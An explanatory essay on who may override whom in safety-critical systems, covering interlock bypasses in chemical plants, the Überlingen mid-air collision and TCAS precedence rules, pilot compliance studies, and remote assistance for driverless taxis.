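Approval rules become dangerous when the approver is unavailable. Temporary emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, is a form of pre-delegated authority that lets someone in a front-line role take a stronger permission immediately and answer for it afterwards. In the invented control room, Maya might be allowed to switch off the tool for fifteen minutes if Tom had not answered within thirty seconds. The software would alert Tom, record her reason and withdraw the permission when the time was up. A safety manager would review her decision the next day.

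Withdrawing emergency permission matters because a permission that outlasts the emergency becomes an ordinary one. Ferraiolo and colleagues call this "timely revocation of trust", and wrote in 2001 that access control designers had generally neglected it because it was complicated. The review also requires a record that the user cannot avoid creating.

Process plants have a similar arrangement for safety interlocks, which prevent dangerous actions, for instance by keeping a valve closed while a vessel is under pressure. Staff sometimes need to bypass an interlock to test it, repair it or deal with an emergency. A bypass permit typically states the interlock, the reason, the time limit, any substitute precautions, and who authorises the bypass and restores the protection. The permit gives staff a controlled way to override a machine output, such as the command to keep the valve closed.

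A permit system works only if interlocks are hard to bypass without a permit. At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the control room operators did not have. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) nevertheless found, in its final 2011 report on an August 2008 explosion there, that operators had bypassed interlocks while restarting a pesticide unit. One interlock should have kept the pesticide methomyl out of a vessel until the vessel contained enough hot solvent.

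According to a CSB statement reported by ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, staff had also bypassed the interlock in earlier runs, with managers' knowledge. Bypassing had become a familiar part of running the unit, even though the password formally reserved the decision for someone else. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records a recommendation that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards.

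### The valve at Illiopolis

In April 2004, a worker at another Formosa plant, in Illiopolis, Illinois, failed to do something he was permitted to do and succeeded in doing something forbidden, within minutes of each other. He was cleaning a reactor, and his job included opening its bottom valve to drain the water. The CSB concluded that he probably went to the wrong reactor, which was in full operation at about 70 pounds per square inch. Although he had permission to drain reactors, he couldn't open this one's valve because an interlock held it closed when the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

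The worker probably assumed that the valve was faulty. The plant had an emergency air hose that workers could connect directly to the valve to bypass the interlock. The procedure required a supervisor to authorise this but not to be present, and the worker did not ask. The valve opened, and vinyl chloride escaped into the building and exploded. The explosion killed five workers, including him, and severely injured three. He was able to use the hose although he had no authority to. The interlock had correctly kept the valve closed, so the danger in this case came from an override that was too easy to use.

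The company had a warning in February, when another operator at the plant used the air hose without authorisation. Managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass, but the staff could not agree on a design before the explosion on 23 April. In 1992, under the previous owner, a hazard analysis had recommended that the supervisor witness each bypass. But when Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders who had been on hand in each area, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant. Later review was no safeguard either, because nobody could tell that a worker had used the hose.

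### Nine kinds of power

Wu and colleagues offer a way to look for such gaps before an accident. They ask who can cause a particular action, regardless of what the rules permit, and distinguish nine powers that people tend to conflate when they use words such as "authorised".

In a second invented case, software at a wastewater works recommends releasing a tank of treated water into a river once sensors indicate that the water is clean. The valve opens if the operator and the shift supervisor both confirm. A maintenance engineer can also open it alone from a service panel.

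| Power | At the wastewater works | What it does not secure |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The software recommends a release | Anyone's agreement |
| Authorisation | The compliance manager decides whether the site's licence permits releases | Approval of this particular tank |
| Approval | The operator and supervisor each confirm this release | An open valve |
| Command | The control system sends the signal to open | Acceptance of the signal at the valve |
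| Policy decision | A program compares the readings with the current limits | Any change to the limits |
| Policy update | The process manager changes the limits | A release, by that change alone |
| Veto | The operator declines to confirm | A block on the service panel |
| Execution | The operator and supervisor together, or the engineer alone, can cause the release | That the release is permitted or wise |
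| Evidence | The records manager keeps, deletes or certifies the log | Any influence on the release it describes |

An administrator can assign the other powers directly, but an analyst has to work out who holds the power of execution by finding every combination of people who could cause the release. A veto applies only to a particular route, so the operator's refusal blocks a release through the ordinary screen but not one through the service panel.

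### Who can cause the release and who can prevent it

Let O, S and E mean that the operator, supervisor and engineer each contribute what a release requires of them. The water flows if:

(O and S) or E

A group is sufficient if its members can cause the release without anyone else's help. All three people together are sufficient, but the release does not need all of them. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. The minimal sufficient groups here are {operator, supervisor} and {engineer}.

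A blocking set can prevent the release if all its members withhold their contributions. It must therefore include at least one member of every minimal sufficient group. The engineer is a sufficient group by himself, so every blocking set must include him and at least one of the operator and the supervisor. The minimal blocking sets are {operator, engineer} and {supervisor, engineer}.

Suppose the operator suspects that dirt on a sensor has caused a false reading and declines to confirm, as her role entitles her to do. Because {operator} is not a blocking set, her refusal alone does not stop the release if the engineer goes ahead. Even she and the supervisor together cannot stop him. The engineer has no part in the official approval procedure, yet nobody can block a release without him.

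Now give the operator an independent stop control that holds the valve closed whatever the others do. The engineer can open the valve only if she leaves the control alone, so her restraint counts as a contribution to his route as well. The water now flows if:

(O and S) or (O and E)

The minimal sufficient groups become {operator, supervisor} and {operator, engineer}. The minimal blocking sets are {operator} and {supervisor, engineer}, so the operator can stop the release alone.

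Wu and colleagues test whether a control is independent by asking whether someone else can change its rules, supply everything it needs to let the action through, disable it, or go around it. If the engineer could disconnect the stop control, he could again release the water alone. If the supervisor could cancel the operator's stop, the supervisor and engineer could release the water without her. Any two of the three people could then cause or prevent the release, and the operator would have lost her individual veto.

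| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient groups | Minimal blocking sets | Can the operator stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {operator, supervisor}, {engineer} | {operator, engineer}, {supervisor, engineer} | No |
| Independent stop control | {operator, supervisor}, {operator, engineer} | {operator}, {supervisor, engineer} | Yes |
| Engineer can disconnect the control | {operator, supervisor}, {engineer} | {operator, engineer}, {supervisor, engineer} | No |
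| Supervisor can cancel the stop | Any two of the three | Any two of the three | No |

With an individual veto, the operator could block a necessary release, such as one that would prevent the tank from overflowing. The type of control matters too. If she collapsed, the engineer could still act if she had to press a button to block a release, but not if she had to hold down a switch to allow one. The calculation shows who has power under each arrangement, but the works still has to decide whether it is more important to avoid wrongly blocking a release or wrongly allowing one.

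Wu and colleagues use a similar structure in their example of a device that produces digital signatures. Whoever issues commands needs the cooperation of whoever controls the device's checks, but an administrator who can install maintenance software can produce a signature alone.

They also analysed a real signing system made by Havenlon, the Chinese security company that employs all three authors and funded the work. In their model, a signature ordinarily needs contributions from five separately controlled parts of the system, including approvals from a user and a cloud service. But the connected Linux computer can replace the certificates used to check those two approvals, so whoever controls it can install certificates that match their own keys and supply both approvals. This reduces the number of parts needed from five to three, although the Linux computer still cannot produce a signature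 without the two remaining hardware components.

Havenlon's employees were well placed to find this route, and they had little reason to invent a weakness in their own product. But outsiders cannot check the finding because the company has not released the source material. The analysis is also based on a model of the code, which may differ from the devices in use.

### What the sets leave out

The accuracy of these results depends on how complete the list of routes is. An analyst who looked only at the control panels in Illiopolis would have wrongly concluded that nobody could open the bottom valve of a pressurised reactor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not discover hidden routes automatically. Asking workers what they do when a valve sticks may reveal more routes than studying the wiring diagram.

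Records of past decisions could also help. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, proposes comparing decision logs with an organisation's documented rules and scoring the difference, but has not yet tested the method. The method might have detected the habitual bypassing at Bayer if the logs recorded it, but it would have missed the air hose.

The sets also leave out time. {operator} is a blocking set even if she has only half a second to reach the stop control. Time pressure can push people towards a forbidden route. Workers on the lower level at Illiopolis did not normally carry radios, but the worker could have climbed the stairs to the upper level to check the reactor's status. The CSB thought this inconvenience may have led him to guess.

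The sets also don't show what people are willing to do. If the engineer at the wastewater works would open the valve in only one dispute out of fifty, the operator's refusal would hold in the other 49, even under the original arrangement. The stop control would remove the remaining risk only if the operator were willing to use it.

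## When the machine outranks a human instruction: aircraft collision avoidance

In most of the arrangements described so far, a person's instruction is supposed to prevail over a machine's output. Airline pilots follow the opposite rule when their aircraft's collision avoidance system conflicts with an air traffic controller. If the system calls for a climb and the controller orders a descent, the crew must climb. International rules did not make this clear in July 2002, when two aircraft collided and 71 people died. One crew had followed the controller's instruction, and the other had followed its collision avoidance system.

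### How the system works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard aircraft computer that works independently of controllers and ground radar. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. It repeats the calculation every second.

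*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, gives two thresholds for aircraft above 20,000 feet. About 48 seconds before the closest point, the crew hears a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, an order to change altitude, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft carry the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

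The system is designed for a pilot who starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that does not create enough separation, the system can order 2,500 feet per minute or a manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

TCAS follows thresholds and rules that engineers wrote in advance, and it does not use machine learning. Investigators can therefore reconstruct exactly why it gave an order, though a crew with 35 seconds left has no time to do so. Pilots face the same conflict of authority as anyone who receives conflicting instructions from a machine and a person entitled to give them, however the machine arrived at its output.

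### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. Controllers in Zurich managed that part of German airspace. One of the two on night duty had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was moving between two workstations because a delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and the main telephone system, and the backup telephone did not work.

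*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, puts the latest safe moment for an ordinary descent instruction at 21:33:49. The controller gave the instruction a minute later, at 21:34:49.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
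| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies | |
| 33 | Copilot objects | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Is busy with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; copilot objects again | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

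Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain was flying from the left-hand seat, with an instructor beside him to familiarise him with the approach to Barcelona. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no assigned function on this flight. The copilot pointed out that the system "says 'climb'". He was told that the controller "is guiding us down", and asked, "descend?"

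The BFU attributes that reply to the instructor, and the FAA to the captain. The airline's papers for the flight listed the captain as pilot in command, but under the Russian aviation authority's rules it was the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command.

The copilot's objection was correct, and it reached the instructor, who was entitled to decide, within about three seconds of the system's order to climb. But the instructor had already called for a descent before the controller finished speaking. Four seconds after the objection, the controller repeated his instruction to descend. This cut off the discussion and, in the BFU's view, reinforced the pilots' decision. The captain briefly pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been responding to the system or to the copilot, but the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the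 rate of descent.

The investigators also suspected that the instructor's autocratic decision made the others less willing to speak, a common problem for junior crew. The copilot still spoke up twice, but he had no precedence rule that everyone in the cockpit accepted. With such a rule, he could have reminded the senior pilot that the climb order took priority, instead of having to persuade him that the machine was right and the controller wrong.

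A neighbouring controller in Karlsruhe also saw the danger, because his radar display gave a collision alert. According to the FAA, he tried to telephone Zurich three times in the last 48 seconds and could not get through. He could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but he had to coordinate with the responsible controller, whom he could not reach, before acting outside his airspace.

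The BFU defended his decision not to broadcast a warning. It believed one would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision, since investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency. This is plausible because the Tupolev's crew already had two conflicting orders. But the rule had a serious gap, because it required coordination without saying what to do if coordination was impossible.

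### What the manuals told the crews

The Tupolev's crew had no consistent guidance to follow. The BFU compared the documents in force at the time, including those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency.

| Document | Guidance to pilots | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO flight procedures | Advisories assist pilots, who keep full authority to use their best judgement | No answer for a conflict with a controller |
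| ICAO technical standards (Annex 10) | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory | Clear, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its advisories except in an emergency | Readers could take "backup" to mean that controllers come first |
| Tupolev operations manual | Carrying out controllers' instructions is among the most important means of avoiding collisions; manoeuvres opposite to an advisory are forbidden | No answer for a conflict between the two |
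| European training leaflet (1998) | Follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicts with it | No legal force for either airline |
| FAA circular (2001) | Follow the advisory unless this is unsafe or the crew definitely has the other aircraft in sight | No legal force for either aircraft, although DHL's training drew on it |

Obeying the controller required a manoeuvre that the Tupolev pilots' manual prohibited. The Tupolev pilots had passed courses on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had simulator training, but their exercises did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

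Earlier incidents had shown that such conflicts could occur. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost identical circumstances (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL published in the month of the accident, describes another case in which a controller who was busy with a different conflict told a Boeing 737 to descend. Seconds later, the system ordered the aircraft flying towards it to descend as well, so the 737's coordinated advisory contradicted the controller.

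### The case for obeying the controller

After the accident, some experts thought the Tupolev's pilots had followed the right rule. Frank Fischer, the president of a German advisory group on air navigation, argued in a letter to *Flight International* that ICAO's rules gave precedence to the controller. He saw TCAS as a last resort where air traffic control was absent or not functioning normally. He pointed out that a controller should have complete information about the traffic in a sector, whereas a pilot has only part. He blamed the accident entirely on air traffic control, and asked why the DHL crew had not stopped descending when they heard the controller's instruction to the Tupolev.

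Yuri Tarshin, who was responsible for aviation standards at the Russian transport ministry, took a different view. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said that European training rules did not specify which order had priority, so the decision was the pilot's. This is closer to the ICAO texts than Fischer's reading, since they left the matter to the commander's judgement. But Tarshin went too far in saying that pilots had no document telling them to obey the system in every case, because the European leaflet of 1998 did roughly that, though only as guidance. Albright, an American pilot, thinks it unfair that many Americans blamed the Russian crew, since only the US rules were clear.

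Fischer's point about information, the strongest part of his case, holds for most of a flight but not for the last half-minute of this one. The Zurich controller's radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds, so he could not yet see that the Boeing was descending when he told the Tupolev that it was still at 36,000 feet. He also placed the Boeing on the wrong side of the Tupolev. TCAS was recalculating every second from altitudes the two aircraft sent each other directly.

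The DHL captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. During the last second of the controller's message to the Tupolev, the collision avoidance system instructed him to descend. The BFU thinks he probably never worked out what the controller's message meant for his own aircraft.

### Why two crews cannot each use their judgement

The best argument for the precedence rule is that an advisory is half of a joint plan. Take two aircraft flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from collision. Each pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which is the standard assumption. It takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the aircraft then has 26.9 seconds at full rate. Its change in altitude is:

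(½ × 25 × 3.1) + (25 × 26.9) ≈ 710 feet

If one crew climbs and the other descends, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the separation is about 710 feet. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft climb or descend together and the separation is zero.

This is why reversing an advisory is much more dangerous than ignoring it. Discretion is also more dangerous when both crews have it. Suppose each crew independently reverses one advisory in ten. The two aircraft will then move in the same direction in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of encounters. If only one crew has discretion and the other always complies, this happens in 10% of encounters. Good judgement by one crew can't fix this, because neither crew knows what the other has decided.

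The system can sometimes prevent a collision by reversing both orders, but designers limited this so that the orders would not keep changing. The version in these aircraft required, among other things, an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. At Überlingen the two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, and the BFU found that they did not meet the conditions for a reversal. The Boeing's crew correctly obeyed the order to descend faster, but this reduced the altitude difference because the Tupolev was descending below them.

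The BFU concluded that crews must be allowed only one response to a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. For example, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. At night, with the aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second, nobody could judge the Boeing's altitude by eye until the last few seconds.

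The BFU also argued, less convincingly, that an advisory takes priority because TCAS issues one only when other safeguards, such as the controller's, have failed or are not working well enough. In many cases, the controller's plan is sound when TCAS issues an advisory. For example, an aircraft may be climbing fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS projects the climb past that altitude and instructs the crew to level off, which they were about to do anyway. Obeying is still a sensible rule, because levelling off slightly early does little harm and the crew may be wrong about which kind of encounter they are in.

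Giving TCAS precedence over the controller means accepting some failures to prevent a more likely one, in which one crew follows TCAS and another follows the controller. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so a crew could in theory obey an advisory and climb towards traffic that only the controller knows about. Airliners also carry a single TCAS unit with no backup.

### The present rule and its exceptions

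When a resolution advisory (RA) conflicts with a controller's instruction, the advisory now prevails. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and airline pilots tell pilots always to follow the advisory and to answer a conflicting instruction with "Unable, TCAS RA". The rule leaves some room for refusal, but a pilot who decides against following an advisory for any reason must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, which fits the arithmetic above.

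Other exceptions concern dangers that TCAS does not handle. Warnings about the ground, a stall or wind shear take priority over its instructions, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft could still cause a crash. A crew with a failed engine may be unable to follow an instruction to climb, so they can switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Some local approach procedures also justify this mode.

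Crews who could see the other aircraft once had more freedom to disregard an advisory. The FAA's 2001 circular let them do so if they had definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and could ensure separation. It also warned that crews who did not respond took responsibility for safety themselves. The federations now tell pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see outside is the one on the display.

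Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller should acknowledge the report and give no further instructions during the manoeuvre, though he may still pass on information about other traffic. Under ICAO procedures already in force in 2002, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre once it left its assigned path to comply with an advisory, so he did not have to answer for a manoeuvre he was not allowed to change. He became responsible again after acknowledging that the crew had returned to that path, or after giving them a new one that they acknowledged.

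But this handover depends on the controller knowing about the advisory. The Zurich controller did not break the rule when he repeated his instruction, because neither crew had yet reported an advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it first directed them to descend, as soon as the radio channel was free, but by then the controller was dealing with the Airbus. The Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. The equipment could in principle have sent the advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function.

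IATA, the airlines' trade association, sets out the crew's duties in guidance based on ICAO's provisions. Pilots must immediately tell the controller about any advisory that requires them to depart from an instruction, and must return to their last assigned altitude once the conflict is over. The advisory overrides the controller's instruction for a matter of seconds, and then the controller's authority resumes.

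### How often pilots follow advisories

A clear rule does not guarantee compliance. The EUROCONTROL study *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft can now transmit the details of a TCAS resolution advisory to ground stations, so the analysts could compare each advisory with the aircraft's vertical speed afterwards. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the transmitted message did not include the speed limit that the pilot had to observe.

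The study's best-known result is that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and flew in the direction opposite to the one advised in 34%. The federations called the trend "alarming", but these figures come from Method A, the stricter of the study's two methods.

| Pilot's response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% (includes no response) | 31% |
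| No response | | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 894 |

Method A applies the thresholds in IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written jointly with EUROCONTROL, and checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B also considers what the aircraft was doing when the order came, and allows for five seconds of reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration. (Its total leaves out level-off advisories shorter than sixteen seconds, but including them barely changes the percentages.)

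The difference matters most for orders to level off. A pilot might receive one while climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, roughly the average vertical speed the study found in such cases. She reacts after the permitted five seconds, then slows the climb at the standard rate of about 483 feet per minute every second. Three seconds later she is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A can count her as moving in the opposite direction, although she has done what the designers expected. Of the 348 "opposite" responses, 315 were to level-off orders.

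Michalski and Drozdowski acknowledge that Method A may overcount opposite responses, and say that onboard data could help show which method is better. Method B, which found very few opposite responses, is more informative about who disobeys the system's instructions because it counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

Even under Method B, pilots fully followed only about a third of orders to climb or descend. In the few close encounters where the analysts could measure the outcome, the aircraft generally passed further apart when the pilot had followed such an order. For orders to descend, the average vertical distance was 407 feet in four cases where the pilot complied and 60 feet in two where Method A classed the pilot's response as opposite to the order. There are far too few cases to establish the size of the benefit, but the difference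 is in the expected direction.

### Non-compliance and contestation

None of these figures measures how often pilots contest an advisory. Contesting one means understanding it and deciding not to follow it. Radar shows only what the aircraft did, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why.

Some pilots make mistakes while trying to obey. In older versions of TCAS, the order to reduce vertical speed was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, reports that many crews increased it instead. The EUROCONTROL analysts also describe a common belief that some pilots delay levelling off until they reach their assigned altitude.

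Pilots are more likely to deliberately refuse an advisory when they consider it unnecessary. Olszta and Olson, who analysed 36,689 advisories from five American terminal areas, note that aviation organisations want fewer alerts when the system's criteria conflict with normal, safe separation. Crews who often get such alerts could reasonably learn to distrust them. The federations therefore advise pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, which prevents some unnecessary advisories.

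The orders to climb or descend that produced no measurable response may be the most likely to have been refused. Under Method B, 63 of 270 orders (23%) fell into this group. Some of the pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. But pilots are generally thought to do this at low altitude, where they can see other traffic more easily, and the study found poor compliance at high altitude too. Above 29,000 feet, only 4 of 28 climb orders counted as followed under Method A.

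Asking pilots could help separate refusal from error. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* describes a voluntary survey that EUROCONTROL's safety researchers used to study why pilots do not comply. The survey received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. Earlier estimates of the share of advisories that pilots failed to follow ranged from 1% to 35%. A voluntary survey is a poor way to narrow that range because people with strong views are more likely to reply, but it can identify reasons that don't appear in radar data.

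Pilots can also prevent resolution advisories by selecting the mode that gives only traffic advisories. The EUROCONTROL study found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights over fourteen days used this mode for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. The analysts believe most of these crews selected it by mistake, though a crew might also choose it to reject resolution advisories in advance.

### When the autopilot flies the advisory

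Manufacturers have responded partly by giving the pilot less to do. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. The autopilot can then carry out the manoeuvre itself. Another Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, which should give pilots fewer reasons to ignore them.

With the newer function engaged, the autopilot flies the advisory unless a pilot intervenes, whereas pilots of the aircraft at Überlingen had to disconnect the autopilot and fly it by hand, so a crew who hesitated did not comply. The federations tell pilots to leave the autopilot connected and watch the manoeuvre closely. This should reduce the delays and misunderstandings that seem to account for much of the non-compliance, while still allowing a pilot to take over if the manoeuvre becomes dangerous.

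A modern system might not have saved the Tupolev. Its crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to begin the descent the controller had ordered, just as TCAS issued a command to climb. Unless they had switched it back on, a modern system could only have shown them how to climb, and they would still have had to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

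## Robotaxis: remote staff who can only advise, and emergency crews outside the system

Airline pilots must follow the collision avoidance system when it conflicts with the air traffic controller, but they can still take the controls if the system fails. A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can take over. Its software drives, and remote employees can suggest what it should do next, but the software may reject their suggestions. Police officers and firefighters have legal authority in the street around the car, but that authority does little to help them if the car has stopped in front of a fire engine and nobody can move it.

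### The people around the car

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office published their replies the next month with its own analysis, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers. Dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's staff only answer questions that a car sends them.

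| Role | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Drives and stops the car, requests advice, delays or rejects suggestions | Must detect that a situation is unclear before it requests advice |
| Remote assistant | Answers questions, approves the car's plan or suggests another | At most companies, cannot steer or brake |
| Incident manager (Waymo's Event Response Team) | Handles collisions, police, passengers and towing | Can move a car only in rare cases, at 2 mph |
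| Field staff | Go to a stranded car and recover it by hand | Have to travel to the car |
| Passenger | Can ask for help, which Tesla's staff give over a voice link | Has no part in the exchange between car and assistant |
| Police and fire crews | Depends on the state | Need the company's equipment or cooperation |

Most remote assistants therefore have only an advisory role: they can give information or suggestions, which the system can reject. Their work can still be important. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The car stayed there until the police arrived.

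### How remote assistance works

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the driving system sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed without help. The request goes to an available assistant with the right certification. Questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car comes to a safe stop and sends a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. For example, the assistant might suggest two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

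The software keeps driving while the assistant considers the question. Waymo says that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before one arrives. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against current conditions, then uses, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once a car has acted on the advice, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car.

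This arrangement makes it hard for assistants to catch an error the car has not flagged. Waymo has about 70 of them on duty at any time, half in the Philippines and half in the United States, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that makes over 400,000 paid trips a week. If the trips were spread evenly, each assistant on duty would cover about 34 an hour. Waymo says it does not expect its assistants to watch for moments when they should intervene. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has its remote staff monitor the fleet, but says they are not "in the loop" until a car requests their help.

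In the five steps from error to correction, the software has to detect the error. If it makes a wrong decision with high confidence, it sends no request, so no assistant can object. An assistant who keeps seeing the same fault can report it afterwards, and Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns.

Assistants also answer to their employer for mistakes. Waymo measures their accuracy and speed, and those who make a mistake lose their certification until they have retrained. The company nevertheless insists that the driving system is responsible for what the car does.

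### Delays and remote driving

Markey's office asked each company for its latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. These figures leave out the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and decide.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can remote staff drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds (US staff), 250 (overseas staff) | No figure | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt |
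| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | No figure | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No figure | No |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 milliseconds | No |
| Aurora | No figure | No figure | No |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

Delay matters most when a person is driving remotely. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car going 25 mph travels about 2.8 metres before its view of the road reaches the remote driver, and another 2.8 metres before her command to brake takes effect, even if she reacts instantly. At 10 mph, the total falls from 5.6 metres to about 2.2, which is a good reason for Tesla to cap the speed.

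Tesla's operators can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and reboot its systems. As a last resort they may drive it, but only if they take over at 2 mph or less and Tesla's driving system grants them access. An operator cannot connect to a car until internal software assigns it to her, so she could not step in on her own initiative if she noticed something wrong.

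Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it reaches the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, responded correctly to a school bus until a human gave it bad advice. The bus had stopped just before eight in the morning to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo, which was empty and coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then drove past the bus.

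According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an automated car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the case is weak evidence that people would have done better.

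All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. His office argued that this case casts doubt on that claim, and it does, but two explanations raised in the report look weak. The assistant was in Michigan, which makes it less likely that she lacked a US driving licence, as Waymo's staff in the Philippines do. The bus had its signals on from before the car stopped until after it left, so even if a slow connection had shown her a picture several seconds old, the signals should have been visible.

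A more likely reason for the failure is that the software could not easily check the advice. Waymo says the car rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, but the assistant had answered a factual question rather than suggested a path. The software had been unable to answer that question itself, and if the lane ahead was clear, a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

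When the NTSB released this preliminary account on 3 March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause. It has since added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

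Waymo's software has also made this mistake without human input. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, explains that cars stopped for school buses but then set off again too early. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after that.

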